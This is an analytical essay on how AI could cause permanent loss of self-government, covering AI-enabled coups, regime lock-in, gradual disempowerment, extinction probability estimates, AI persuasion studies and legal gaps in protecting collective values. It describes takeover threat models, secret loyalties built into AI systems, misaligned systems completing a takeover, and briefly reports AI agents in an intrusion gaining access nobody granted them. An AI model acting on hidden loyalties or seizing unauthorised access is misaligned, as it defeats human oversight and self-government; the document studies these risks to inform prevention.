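A dictator needs other people to arrest protesters and collect taxes. Soldiers can refuse to fire, and officials can delay, leak or resign. This need for cooperation is one of the oldest limits on tyranny, and it does not depend on a constitution. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-enabled coups* that AI could remove that limit by doing these people's work.

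They describe three ways this could happen. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to one person instead of the law, perhaps under emergency powers. A developer could build secret loyalties into AI systems, which the government and army would then adopt without knowing whom the systems served. Or a few people could have exclusive access to the most advanced AI and use it to plan strategy, design weapons or attack computer networks while everyone else worked with weaker tools.

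All three depend on AI systems that are capable enough to replace people and reliable enough to trust with a coup. No such coup has happened, and the July agents were unreliable. The danger also depends on rules that governments and companies can still write. Davidson and his co-authors recommend that AI systems refuse to help with coups, that independent auditors look for hidden loyalties, and that several institutions share access to powerful systems. A military that required human officers to approve the use of force would preserve some of the old limit, provided the officers were able to refuse.

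An attempted coup by people could also lead to an AI takeover. A reader commenting on *AI-enabled coups* points out that anyone who attempts such a coup has to trust AI systems to seize power, and cannot easily use other people to keep those systems in check. If the systems turned out to be misaligned, the plotters would have completed most of the steps of an AI takeover for them.

A future under human rulers would probably keep more of what people value than one under misaligned AI, but people would lose self-government. Whether that loss was permanent would depend on how long the rulers could stay in power.

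### How a regime could stop collapsing

Most dictatorships end. *AGI and Lock-in*, a 2022 report by Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman (cited here in its 2023 web edition), examines whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) could change this. It defines AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. The report argues that AGI would make it feasible to build institutions that pursue fixed goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. It mostly addresses whether this is possible, not how likely it is.

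The first step is to preserve the goals. Written constitutions leave gaps because the people who wrote them cannot answer later questions. An institution with AGI could store an artificial mind that understood its founders' wishes, and consult it on new cases. It would protect the data by keeping several copies and correcting errors. If each of three copies of a digit has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, and the errors are independent, a majority vote fails about three times in a million. With five copies, it fails about once in a hundred million. The institution would store the copies in different places, because an earthquake could damage every copy in one building.

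An AI system may come to behave differently even if its data stays intact, because it has to learn about the world in order to act in it, and learning may alter its goals. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest restarting an original copy of the system for important decisions, or having many copies vote. As a last resort, the institution could ban the kinds of thinking that might change its mind, including philosophy. They are less sure about keeping behaviour stable than about storing the data, and they assume that people have solved alignment. They expect misaligned systems to take over instead if people keep building more capable AI but never solve alignment.

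The institution would also have to escape the usual causes of collapse. Enemies destroyed the Nazis' "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years, but a world government would have no such enemies. An AI ruler, or a human ruler kept from ageing by medicine, would leave no succession crisis, though this may matter less than it seems. The report cites an analysis by Anders Sandberg that found dictators would last only about four years longer on average if they did not age. Revolts and defections would be harder if loyal AI did the work of the army and police. Inventions have also upset established orders, as printing did when it helped to spread Protestantism, but a regime that dominated everyone else could control how people used new technology.

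How long would such a regime last? If h is the chance that it collapses in any one year, and h never changes, its chance of surviving for T years is:

(1 − h)^T

| Yearly chance of collapse | Lasts a century | Lasts a millennium | Lasts a million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6% | Practically 0 | Practically 0 |
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | Practically 0 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | Practically 0 |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | Practically 0 |
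| 0.0001% | 99.99% | 99.9% | 37% |

A regime with a 1% yearly chance of collapse would be unusually stable, but it would probably fall within a century. Even at 0.01%, it would almost certainly be gone within a million years, the typical species lifetime that Ord uses as a yardstick. If h is constant and above zero, collapse is eventually certain.

Lock-in therefore requires h to keep falling. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman note that a regime need not be perfectly stable at the start, because it can use each secure decade to make itself more secure. If h is 1% a year in the first decade and halves each decade after that, the regime has about an 82% chance of never collapsing.

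For h to fall this far, the regime has to deal with every cause of collapse, because h can't be lower than the risk from any one cause that remains. Suppose foreign war, revolt, defection and quarrels among the rulers each bring a 1% yearly chance of collapse. If AI eliminated three of these, h would still be 1%. For h to be 0.01%, the four causes would have to average a 1 in 40,000 chance a year. The AI systems would have to stay loyal through every upgrade and keep the economy running without workers who could strike. The rulers would have to avoid falling out, and no independent power could remain anywhere on Earth.

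That list is demanding, and no known regime has satisfied it. The Cold Takes essay *Weak point in "most important century"* names lock-in as one of the weakest parts of its author's case that this century could shape the very long run, and calls his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy". Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman later supplied much of the missing detail. They think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years, leaving aside possible encounters with aliens. But they concede that their arguments do not identify and exclude every source of drift.

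Although h is uncertain, even a modest probability that lock-in is feasible is enough to make it worth preventing. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI would bring h down to 0.01% a year and a 90% chance that h would be 5%. The regime would then have about a 9% chance of lasting a millennium, almost all of it from the first possibility. Averaging the two values of h first would hide this risk, because a regime with an h of 4.5% a year has practically no chance of lasting that long.

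### Doubts about speed and power

Both routes depend on AI becoming very capable and gaining real power before institutions can adapt. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad disputes the idea that AI will improve itself at an accelerating rate until it far surpasses humans. The mathematician I. J. Good proposed a version of this idea in 1965. Thorstad argues that good ideas become harder to find as a field advances, that physical limits eventually apply, and that adding computing power tends to bring less than proportional gains in intelligence.

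He also points to bottlenecks. Suppose AI does 90% of the work of AI research a hundred times faster, but the other 10%, such as building chips and waiting for experiments, takes as long as before. Research as a whole then becomes only about nine times faster. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) notes that some AI systems can now propose and test changes to themselves, including changes that make them better at making further changes, but that results like these alone do not demonstrate a self-sustaining acceleration.

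Thorstad's argument is strongest against scenarios in which AI goes from human level to overwhelming superiority in weeks, and weaker against the two routes described here. *AGI and Lock-in* assumes only roughly human-level AI, and a coup would need AI that could replace soldiers and officials, not a superintelligence. A parliament would also struggle to keep up with a ninefold acceleration.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, raise a different doubt in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change the world about as much as electricity did, and at a similar pace. A new capability has to become a product, and organisations then have to change how they work, which takes decades. They also distinguish a system's intelligence from its power, which depends on the access people give it. People can limit that access with monitoring, restricted permissions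 and other ordinary safety engineering. An AI that pursued its instructions in dangerous ways would probably fail in minor jobs long before anyone gave it an important one.

The Hugging Face intrusion partly supports this argument. OpenAI had left out ordinary protections that it says would have made a large difference. But the intrusion is hard to reconcile with the distinction between intelligence and power, because the agents used their skill to gain access that nobody had given them. Slow adoption in hospitals and law firms also offers little reassurance if the problem starts inside an AI company, where adoption is fastest. The argument is more convincing when applied to coups, because armies replace people slowly, and soldiers can refuse orders until they are replaced. But a leader who wants to remove that check has a strong reason to speed up the replacement.

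### What the probability estimates rest on

Many people in the field estimate the probability of such an outcome, often called p(doom). The research group AI Impacts ran the largest recent survey, polling AI researchers in December 2024 and publishing the results in September 2026. *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, from the Czech technology site SMARTmania, reports that the survey received 1,489 answers on extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment. The table lists the survey results alongside some individual estimates, including one from International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026).

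| Who | Outcome and period | Estimate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers in the AI Impacts survey | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | Median 10%, mean 18% | SMARTmania |
| Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at the AI company Anthropic | Extinction within a decade | Over 10% | L.A. Times |
| Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks | Extinction within a decade | 10% is "not an unreasonable estimate" | International Business Times |
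| Geoffrey Irving, formerly at OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Extinction, no period stated | About 50% | *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* |
| Marcus Williams of OpenAI | Extinction within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | Reportedly 70% | *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* |

These numbers measure different things. Williams' figure applies only if nobody slows AI down, while most of the others leave open what governments will do. Such details are easily lost. Hubinger spoke of "the next decade", but the summary at the top of the L.A. Times article shortened this to "this decade", and a critic of his estimate took it to mean 2030. Other researchers give no number. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano as seeing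 "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

The survey has a broader sample than the individual estimates, but only about a tenth of those invited took part, and people who worry about AI may have been more willing to answer. The respondents also disagree widely. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, reports that a quarter of them put the chance at 1% or less and a quarter at 25% or more, and he concludes that the field cannot agree on anything. The median in AI Impacts' previous survey was about 5%, according to AlexChalk (2025) in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*. The apparent doubling may partly reflect different wording or respondents.

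Part of the disagreement comes from multiplying probabilities. Someone who gives each of the four premises an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, gets 41% for the whole argument, while someone who gives each 50% gets 6%. They differ only moderately on each premise, and no experiment can yet settle who is right.

Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that p(doom) sounds scientific but has no data behind it. Narayanan and Kapoor made the case in more detail in a 2024 essay. Insurers can estimate the chance of a car crash from past crashes, and astronomers can calculate the chance of an asteroid impact from known orbits, but estimates of the chance of human extinction by AI have no such basis. Hinton, whose own estimates have ranged from 10% to 20%, called such figures a "wild guess", Axios reports.

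Asking more sources does not necessarily make a risk estimate more reliable. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) put a question from a survey of AI researchers to 241 language models from 33 developers, and their answers came to about 10%. The models were trained on human writing, in which that figure is common, so their agreement probably adds little independent evidence.

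The critics are right that 10% is not a measurement, but that doesn't mean the true risk is small, because we also know too little to support an estimate of 0.1%. A reader of Hanania's article argues that some forecasters may give low estimates because they expect governments to regulate AI, in which case their optimism is no argument against regulation.

There is even less evidence about the second route. The AI Impacts question concerns the disempowerment of the human species, so a dictatorship run by a few humans may not count. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which surveyed 272 experts over three rounds in late 2025, covered the centralisation of power. The experts gave it more than a 10% chance of leading to a catastrophic outcome by 2030, even if governments and companies took practical precautions. But the study's examples of a catastrophic outcome include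 a financial loss of over 100 billion dollars, which is far less severe than the permanent loss of self-government.

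## How core values could be lost gradually

People could also lose control of their future without a coup or an escaped AI. Over years or decades, ordinary uses of AI might weaken the institutions that protect core values, or remove their reasons for serving people. This idea is common in academic writing. Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024) reviewed 86 papers for *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* and concluded that AI risks to whole societies tend to build up gradually rather than appear suddenly. They recorded what researchers had written without judging whether it was right.

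### Many small harms and one shock

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes decisive from accumulative risk. A decisive risk is the possibility of an abrupt event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence, that causes extinction or an unrecoverable decline. An accumulative risk comes from smaller harms that build up and interact, until a shock that society would once have survived causes it to collapse permanently. Climate change is similar in that it results from many tonnes of carbon dioxide, none of which does noticeable damage alone.

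Her example takes place in 2040, when AI runs much of daily life and five kinds of harm have been building up for years.

| Harm | The world in 2040 | What society loses |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Personalised AI propaganda and fake video flood public debate | Agreement on basic facts |
| Insecurity | Criminals use hacked household devices to attack power grids, and small laboratories design pathogens with AI | Safe infrastructure |
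| Surveillance | Democracies and dictatorships alike monitor their citizens | Trust in government and the courage to speak out |
| Economic disruption | Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, and rival American-led and Chinese-led blocs have split the world economy | Secure incomes and international cooperation |
| Rights infringements | AI systems profile people unfairly and collect their private data | Privacy and equal treatment |

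A cyberattack then cuts the power on three continents at once. Markets crash and riots break out. Many people no longer believe what they read, which makes it harder to restore order, and governments are too busy with their own crises to respond together. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation may never recover.

Whether small harms accumulate depends on how fast society repairs them. Suppose a society's resilience starts at 100, AI harms remove 5 points a year, and institutions repair a fixed share of the outstanding damage each year. The damage stops growing when yearly repairs equal yearly harm:

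lasting damage = yearly harm ÷ share repaired each year

If institutions repair 20% of the damage each year, damage levels off at 25 points and resilience at 75. If they repair only 10%, both level off at 50. Two societies facing the same harms could therefore fare differently in a shock that takes 60 points of resilience to survive, because only the one with the faster repair rate would survive it. This makes the accumulative argument strongest if the harms also slow repair. Kasirzadeh argues that they do, because a system's capacity to correct itself shrinks as disruptions pile up. For instance, a public that distrusts all news will struggle to agree on what needs fixing.

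Her scenario would support this argument better if its trigger were smaller. Simultaneous blackouts on three continents would be a disaster even for a healthy society, so it is hard to tell how much the earlier harms contributed. The scenario also doesn't explain why survivors could never rebuild. Past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that today's world is far more interconnected, as the COVID-19 pandemic showed, but interconnection explains why a collapse would spread, not why it would be permanent. The scenario is therefore a better argument for a catastrophic risk than for an existential one, and Kasirzadeh mentions this weaker version of her hypothesis.

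### Institutions that stop needing people

A gradual loss needs no final shock if it ends in a state in which people cannot regain their influence. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how this could happen even if no AI system tried to seize power and each one did what its users asked. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Economies, states and cultures now serve people fairly well.
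2. They do so partly because people steer them on purpose, for example by voting, and partly because they depend on people's work, taxes and attention.
3. AI that does the same work better or more cheaply removes that dependence.
4. These institutions then drift away from what people want, and each one's drift speeds up the others'.
5. Eventually people can no longer influence decisions or obtain resources, and they have no means of recovering that power.

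In the United States, labour income makes up about 60% of GDP and consumer spending about 70%. Most of the economy therefore consists of people making things that other people want. If AI does the work, wages shrink, and so does people's share of spending. A firm that insists on human managers may lose out to faster competitors that let AI make the decisions. Students have less reason to train for a profession that AI may take over, and the resulting shortage of trained people makes AI more attractive.

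Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army. Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which live largely on income such as oil revenue and depend less on their citizens' consent. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies might be in the same position. Norway is a stable democracy despite its large oil revenues, but it was a democracy before it found oil, and most of its adults still work and pay tax. Its history suggests that strong institutions can survive when a government comes to depend less on its citizens, but not that they could survive if it stopped depending on them altogether.

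Culture has depended on people because ideas spread through human minds, so an ideology that destroyed its followers eventually ran out of them. AI systems can now produce and pass on ideas too. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed a volatile persona called Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it online, and the posts entered the training data of later models. Other companies' models could then imitate Sydney after a few lines of prompting. The persona did little harm, but it spread partly because machines could reproduce it easily.

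Fixing one institution may put more strain on another. Suppose AI takes most jobs, and a government responds by taxing AI companies and paying every citizen an income. Nobody goes hungry, but citizens now depend on a state that no longer relies on their work. The companies can spend profits on lobbying and advertising, as the tobacco industry did for decades, to keep taxes low and public opinion favourable. If the government then takes control of AI-made media to protect people from manipulation, it gains power over what voters believe.

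The result could be relative or absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable and may grow richer, but they decide very little. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to obtain land, energy or food because AI-run businesses outbid them, and they could eventually go extinct. Relative disempowerment is an existential catastrophe only if it is permanent and a comfortable life without influence is worth far less than a free one.

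### Evidence on beliefs, values and decisions

Researchers have measured some of the ways AI influences what people believe, value and do, but nobody can yet observe how a gradual loss of core values would end.

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, studied whether chatbots could trap a population in false beliefs. A user tells a chatbot what she thinks, the developer trains the next version on conversations like hers, and the new version repeats her opinion back to her. She takes this as independent confirmation and grows more confident. Their mathematical model contains one AI and a number of users who never talk to one another. Everyone ends up with a false belief if

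number of users × weight the AI gives each user's belief × weight each user gives the AI's belief > 1

A weight of 1 means taking a belief to be as reliable as its holder claims, and 0 means ignoring it. With 100 users and weights of 0.08, the product is 0.64 (100 × 0.08 × 0.08), and everyone eventually finds the truth. With weights of 0.12, the product is 1.44, and everyone settles on something false, even though each user keeps gathering honest evidence of their own. The model leaves out fact-checking and other ways an AI could learn the truth independently of its users.

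Qiu and colleagues then analysed 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through another website over about a year. If feedback narrows opinion, the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages should shrink, and shrink faster after each model update. The variety fell in GPT-4 conversations but rose in GPT-3.5 conversations. The trend turned downward at all three updates for which they had data. Among the most active 1% of users, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety after updates, but only two results were statistically significant.

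They call this early-stage evidence and do not know why the drops occurred. Messages show what people wanted to discuss, which may differ from what they believe. A year of data also cannot show whether the lost variety would return.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used AI to grade 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They looked for conversations that could damage users' own judgment by giving them false beliefs, replacing their moral judgment or making important personal decisions for them.

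A severe potential for false beliefs was the most common of these problems, at 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief appeared in 0.048%, and signs that a user had acted against their own values in 0.018%. The grader found no case in which a user's value judgments had become distorted. These rates are low, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with a severe potential for false beliefs. The problems were concentrated in personal matters. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate potential for disempowerment, compared with under 1% of those about software development.

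Users liked these conversations, which may be the finding most relevant to gradual disempowerment. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with at least a moderate potential for disempowerment received a thumbs-up more often than average. Their share of the set also rose between late 2024 and late 2025, though this might reflect a change in who was giving feedback. Developers use such ratings in training, so the ordinary commercial incentive to please users could make the problem worse.

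None of this shows a permanent loss. Some users regretted sending messages Claude had drafted, with phrases such as "it wasn't me". Their regret is evidence of harm, but it also means they had recovered their own judgment. Users who never noticed a problem would not express regret, so Sharma and colleagues treat their figures as a lower bound. They examined conversations one at a time and could not follow a person's judgment over the years. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic, and the other two had co-written *Gradual Disempowerment*.

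*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the experiments on political opinion, participants rated a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person who tried to persuade them, and rated it again. The human persuaders included elite debaters, four of them world champions. These debaters chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win cash prizes.

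| Human persuaders | AI's lead in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching with the AI that beat them | 4.1 |
| The coached debaters, against an AI limited to human speed and message length | 0.0 |

The last row suggests that the AI won by supplying more information. Its replies averaged 294 words and began almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. AI also influenced what people did. In another experiment, it was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to give real money to charity.

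The participants gave their second rating right after the conversation, and people can change their minds again. In an election, rival campaigns with equally good AI might partly cancel each other out. For persuasion to cause a permanent loss, someone would also have to keep competing persuaders away, for example by controlling the only AI systems people could talk to.

These studies concern people's relationship with chatbots and do not test the central claim of gradual disempowerment, that institutions stop serving people once they no longer need them. The closest thing to a direct measure is labour's share of the economy, which Kulveit and colleagues report has stayed near 60% in the United States for over a century.

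### Recovery and resistance

Self-government might survive a slow build-up of AI harms, since democracies have recovered from severe attacks before. In 1975 India's prime minister, Indira Gandhi, declared a state of emergency, jailed her opponents and censored the press. When she held an election in 1977, voters removed her. In December 2024 South Korea's president declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. Members voted the order down within hours, while many soldiers held back.

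Kulveit and colleagues answer that even the worst systems in history relied on people, so people kept some influence over them and their basic needs could not be ignored forever. AI could remove that dependence, as it could in the coups described earlier. This reply is convincing for a society where AI has already replaced most officials, soldiers and workers. Until then, people still have the means to stop the process, and Kulveit and colleagues have to show that people would not use those means in time.

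Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks that many of them would. He objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group both describe feedback that makes harms worse but neglect feedback that would limit them. New technology has often provoked organised resistance. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and striking Hollywood writers demanded rules on AI in 2023. The workers AI threatens today are often skilled professionals, who may be better at organising. Jedlička also expects AI to spread differently in the United States, the European Union and China, so some regions might keep their self-government even if others lost it.

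His criticism of Kasirzadeh is somewhat overstated, since she allows for partial recoveries. Resistance can also fail. Jedlička acknowledges that the Luddites had little lasting effect, and he thinks AI could divide societies into hostile camps, which might itself do serious damage. Competition also makes regional differences less reassuring, because a country that limits AI may fall behind richer, better-armed rivals that do not. For this reason, Kulveit and colleagues regard limits on AI's influence, such as compulsory human oversight of critical decisions, mostly as stopgaps. They believe people can still intervene but admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

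### When a harm counts as a contribution

A theory of slow decline is hard to refute because, if society holds up, a supporter can always say that the damage has not yet reached the critical threshold. Kasirzadeh does not say where that threshold lies. She answers the objection that her model is too complex to be useful by saying that the complexity is realistic, and she calls for better monitoring and computer simulations. The complexity may be realistic, but the theory still has to rule out some outcomes.

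An account of gradual loss is easier to test if it is divided into steps that can be checked separately. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) does this for one scenario, in which AI becomes more capable, its use spreads, it displaces workers, and people can no longer afford what they need to survive. If nearly every business used highly capable AI and labour's share of GDP stayed at 60%, that would be evidence against the scenario. Kulveit and colleagues propose further indicators, including AI's share of GDP, the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and the complexity of legislation. These indicators could show whether people's influence was shrinking, but not whether they could win it back.

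"Existential" could also be used too broadly, to cover almost any harm. Biased hiring software slightly reduces trust, and low trust makes a society more fragile, so by this reasoning biased hiring software is an existential risk. The ambiguity of "risk" contributes to the problem. Kasirzadeh notes that the word can mean an unwanted event, its cause, its probability or its expected harm.

The concept of a risk factor avoids this confusion. A risk factor makes a catastrophe more likely without being one itself, as high blood pressure does with strokes. In *The Precipice*, Ord gives war between great powers as an example. The size of a factor's contribution is:

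contribution = chance of catastrophe with the factor − chance without it

If the chance of an existential catastrophe this century is 10% with widespread AI manipulation and 9% without it, manipulation contributes one percentage point, which would be a strong reason to prevent it. One company's biased hiring software contributes too little to detect, so calling it existential would be misleading, however badly it wrongs the applicants. These contributions also cannot simply be added together. If a collapse requires both widespread distrust and a cyberattack, removing either one prevents it, so by this calculation each would count as contributing the whole risk.

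In Kasirzadeh's scenario, most of the five harms are risk factors, while the blackouts and wars cause the destruction. Gradual disempowerment is different because people's permanent loss of influence would itself be the catastrophe, even if no single step towards it was large. In the earlier example of the bloodless takeover, the chance of self-government fell from 60% to 5% overnight, and the future lost 77% of its expected value. If the chance fell in eleven equal steps instead, no step would remove more than a quarter of the remaining expected value, but the total loss would be the same.

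Ord uses "catastrophe" to mean "a single decisive event", so one of the eleven steps would have to be that event. The expected-value definition can count the whole process as the catastrophe, which seems more sensible, since people would lose just as much whether or not one step was decisive. Each step would still look too small to justify drastic action.

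## How a threat to a value differs from harm to an individual

A harm too small to justify drastic action may also be too small for anyone to complain about. Courts mostly wait for an injured person to come forward, so they can miss the loss of a value even when many people each feel it slightly.

### Harm to a person, a group and a society

In *Beyond the individual*, Smuha (2021) classifies AI harms by whose interest they set back. She defines harm as a wrongful setback to an interest, including a breach of a right that causes no physical injury. Individual harm affects an identifiable person. Collective harm is the sum of the harms suffered by people who have something in common, such as skin colour. Societal harm affects an interest of society as a whole, which Smuha regards as more than the sum of its members' interests.

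One AI system can cause individual, collective and societal harm. Suppose police use facial-recognition software that makes more mistakes with dark-skinned faces. A Black man whom they wrongly stop suffers individual harm, and all the people they stop because of the same bias suffer collective harm. Smuha argues that there is also a societal harm, because everyone, including white people and people who never pass a camera, has an interest in living in a society that treats its citizens equally. Similarly, people who never go to court have an interest in judges who understand the software they rely on.

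Individual lawsuits often fail to protect such interests. A person may not know that software has harmed her, which Smuha calls the knowledge gap problem. If she does know, the harm may be too small to justify a lawsuit (the threshold problem). She may also have agreed to the software's use in return for a free service, without caring how it affects others (the egocentrism problem). Suppose a company's unlawful profiling does the equivalent of €20 in harm to each of 5 million people, and a lawsuit costs €5,000. The total harm is €100 million, yet nobody has a financial reason to sue alone.

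Some proposals still start from the individual. Homeland Security News Wire's *How Should AI Be Regulated?* suggests building AI law around the interests that AI can threaten, and lists privacy, autonomy, equality and safety. It describes autonomy, for example, in terms of systems that exploit a person's vulnerabilities. The list omits self-government and the rule of law, although the article says other interests may matter.

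### The conditions that rights depend on

Yeung (2019), in *Responsibility and AI*, a study for the Council of Europe, argues that AI could weaken the conditions people need in order to exercise any rights at all. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People can use their rights only under certain social and technical conditions. For example, they have to be able to think and choose for themselves.
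2. AI can weaken these conditions through many separate uses, each of which may do little harm or have the user's consent.
3. Human rights law mostly responds to breaches of particular people's rights.
4. The conditions can therefore wear away without a breach that a court could stop.

Yeung draws on the American legal scholar Julie Cohen, who points out that human rights rest on unexamined assumptions about the physical world, such as that no one can watch everyone at once. Suppose a city installs cameras to manage traffic, shops install them to catch thieves, and phone companies sell location data with their customers' consent. Protests remain legal, but anyone thinking of joining one has to assume that the authorities could find out, so some people stay at home. It would be hard to say who had violated their right to assemble, or when.

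David Leslie, an ethicist at Queen Mary University of London, made a similar point in oral evidence to the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights for its inquiry *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2025). He said that surveillance can discourage people from speaking and assembling, and that society now has to spell out conditions of everyday life that it used to take for granted.

New rights may not solve the problem. The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly has suggested a right to meaningful human contact, for instance in the care of elderly people. Yeung doubts that this right would prevent a society from becoming less humane overall. A care-home resident might use it to ask for a human nurse, but the right would not ensure that enough people still trained as nurses.

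The third premise can be challenged because states also have positive obligations, and a court might find that a government had failed to protect the conditions for exercising rights. The evidence for the second premise is limited, since Yeung mostly describes what AI could do and acknowledges that no institution monitors these conditions. She considered only AI that already existed or was plausible within five years, and left out mass unemployment and military uses. Her argument therefore doesn't depend on superintelligence, but it also doesn't show that the damage would be permanent, which it would have to be to count as an existential catastrophe.

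### Seven points of comparison

The table compares a typical risk to an individual right with a typical risk to a core value.

| Point | Risk to an individual right | Risk to a core value |
|---|---|---|
| Who is harmed | One or more particular people | Everyone who relies on the value, perhaps including future generations |
| Whether anyone can identify a victim | Usually, though the victim may not know what happened | Often only by naming the whole population |
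| Causation | A decision injures a person | Many systems and organisations contribute, sometimes over years |
| Who owes the duty | A particular company or public authority | Often unclear, though the state has the main responsibility |
| Reversibility | Someone can often correct the decision, but not a death | Elections, courts and reforms may help, but not after lock-in or extinction |
| Compensation | Money can make up for part of the loss | Paying each person does not rebuild an institution |
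| Whether harms add up across persons | Roughly, since two wrongful arrests are about twice as bad as one | Not reliably, since damage may stay slight until it passes a threshold |

Causation is hard to establish partly because when many people contribute to a result, it's hard to hold any of them responsible. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. Smuha finds it at three levels. Components from different suppliers interact inside an AI system, several employees shape how an organisation uses it, and many organisations use similar systems at once.

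This also limits what one person can do by refusing consent. Luminate's *The Data Delusion* compares harms from data collection to those from carbon dioxide emissions. A neighbour's car and a factory on another continent affect a person more than her own emissions do. Similarly, someone who never shares her data still lives under the government that other people's data helped to elect.

### A wrongful arrest and a benefits scandal

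Police in Florida arrested Robert Dillon, a commercial crabber, for a crime in a city he had never visited. Facial-recognition software had given his face a 93% similarity score, according to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man*. The American Civil Liberties Union, a rights group, alleges that police obtained a warrant based on the match while concealing evidence that cleared him. He sued the police in June 2026. ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest Due to False Facial Recognition* (2026) counts him among 15 people in the United States known to have been wrongfully arrested because of a false facial-recognition match.

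Dillon's case closely fits the middle column of the table. He is an identifiable victim, and a false match led to a warrant and a night in jail. The police owed him a duty, but US police are liable for a false arrest only if they lacked probable cause (sufficient grounds for suspicion), according to Biometric Update's coverage of a similar case in Reno.

People can also get compensation through courts and settlements. Detroit agreed in 2024 to pay $300,000 to Robert Williams, whom its police had arrested after a false match, Biometric Update reports. A Louisiana sheriff's office paid $200,000 to Randal Reid, who had spent nearly a week in jail (Biometric Update, *Wrongful arrest in US linked to facial recognition error leads to $200K settlement*). Money does not always repair all the harm, and the ACLU of Georgia reports that a woman who lost her job because of such an arrest was still trying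 to recover five years later.

Individual claims can also protect a wider interest. Fortune (2024) reports that the Williams settlement requires Detroit police to review cases from 2017 to 2023 in which they used facial recognition, and that a prosecutor will be told of any arrest made without independent evidence. The review may help people who never sued, though it is happening only because one injured man brought a claim.

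The Dutch childcare benefits scandal falls between harm to individuals and a threat to a value. Between about 2005 and 2019, the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused an estimated 26,000 parents of benefit fraud. It often demanded back everything a family had received, sometimes tens of thousands of euros, over a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution. From 2013 it used a self-learning risk model to choose which applications officials should check. Amnesty International found in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the model treated the lack of Dutch nationality as a sign of higher risk. But the harsh repayment rule did not come from the software. Officials applied it, and the country's highest administrative court upheld it until October 2019.

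Each parent had a claim as an individual. The state has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims and offered each at least €30,000. The Dutch data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million for using nationality data unlawfully. In 2018 the tax authority still held dual-nationality records on about 1.4 million people, far more than it accused.

Some of the harm is hard to trace even when the families can be identified. Statistics Netherlands reported that the authorities had taken about 2,000 children of affected parents into care, but it did not find that the wrongful accusations had made this more likely. The effects of the parents' financial problems, their earlier circumstances and decisions by child protection services are difficult to separate.

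The scandal also damaged the rule of law. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2020 that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and blamed ministers, parliament and the administrative courts as well as the tax authority. The government resigned the next month. Payments to parents could not restore confidence in the courts that had failed them. But journalists, lawyers and members of parliament had exposed the injustice, and the courts had changed their approach. The loss was far from existential because the institutions could still correct themselves.

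### A manipulated election and human extinction

In a hypothetical election with 10 million voters, candidate A would have won by 40,000 votes, but an AI system targets A's supporters with misleading personal messages, and 25,000 of them switch to candidate B. Each switch changes the margin by two votes, so B wins by 10,000.

None of the voters can show that the campaign injured them. Nobody forced them to vote as they did, and officials counted their ballots correctly. A voter who switched may not know why, and would struggle to prove that the messages changed her mind. Even if she could prove it, her own vote didn't change the result, since undoing one switch would only cut B's lead from 10,000 to 9,998. But together, the votes the campaign switched changed who governs the country.

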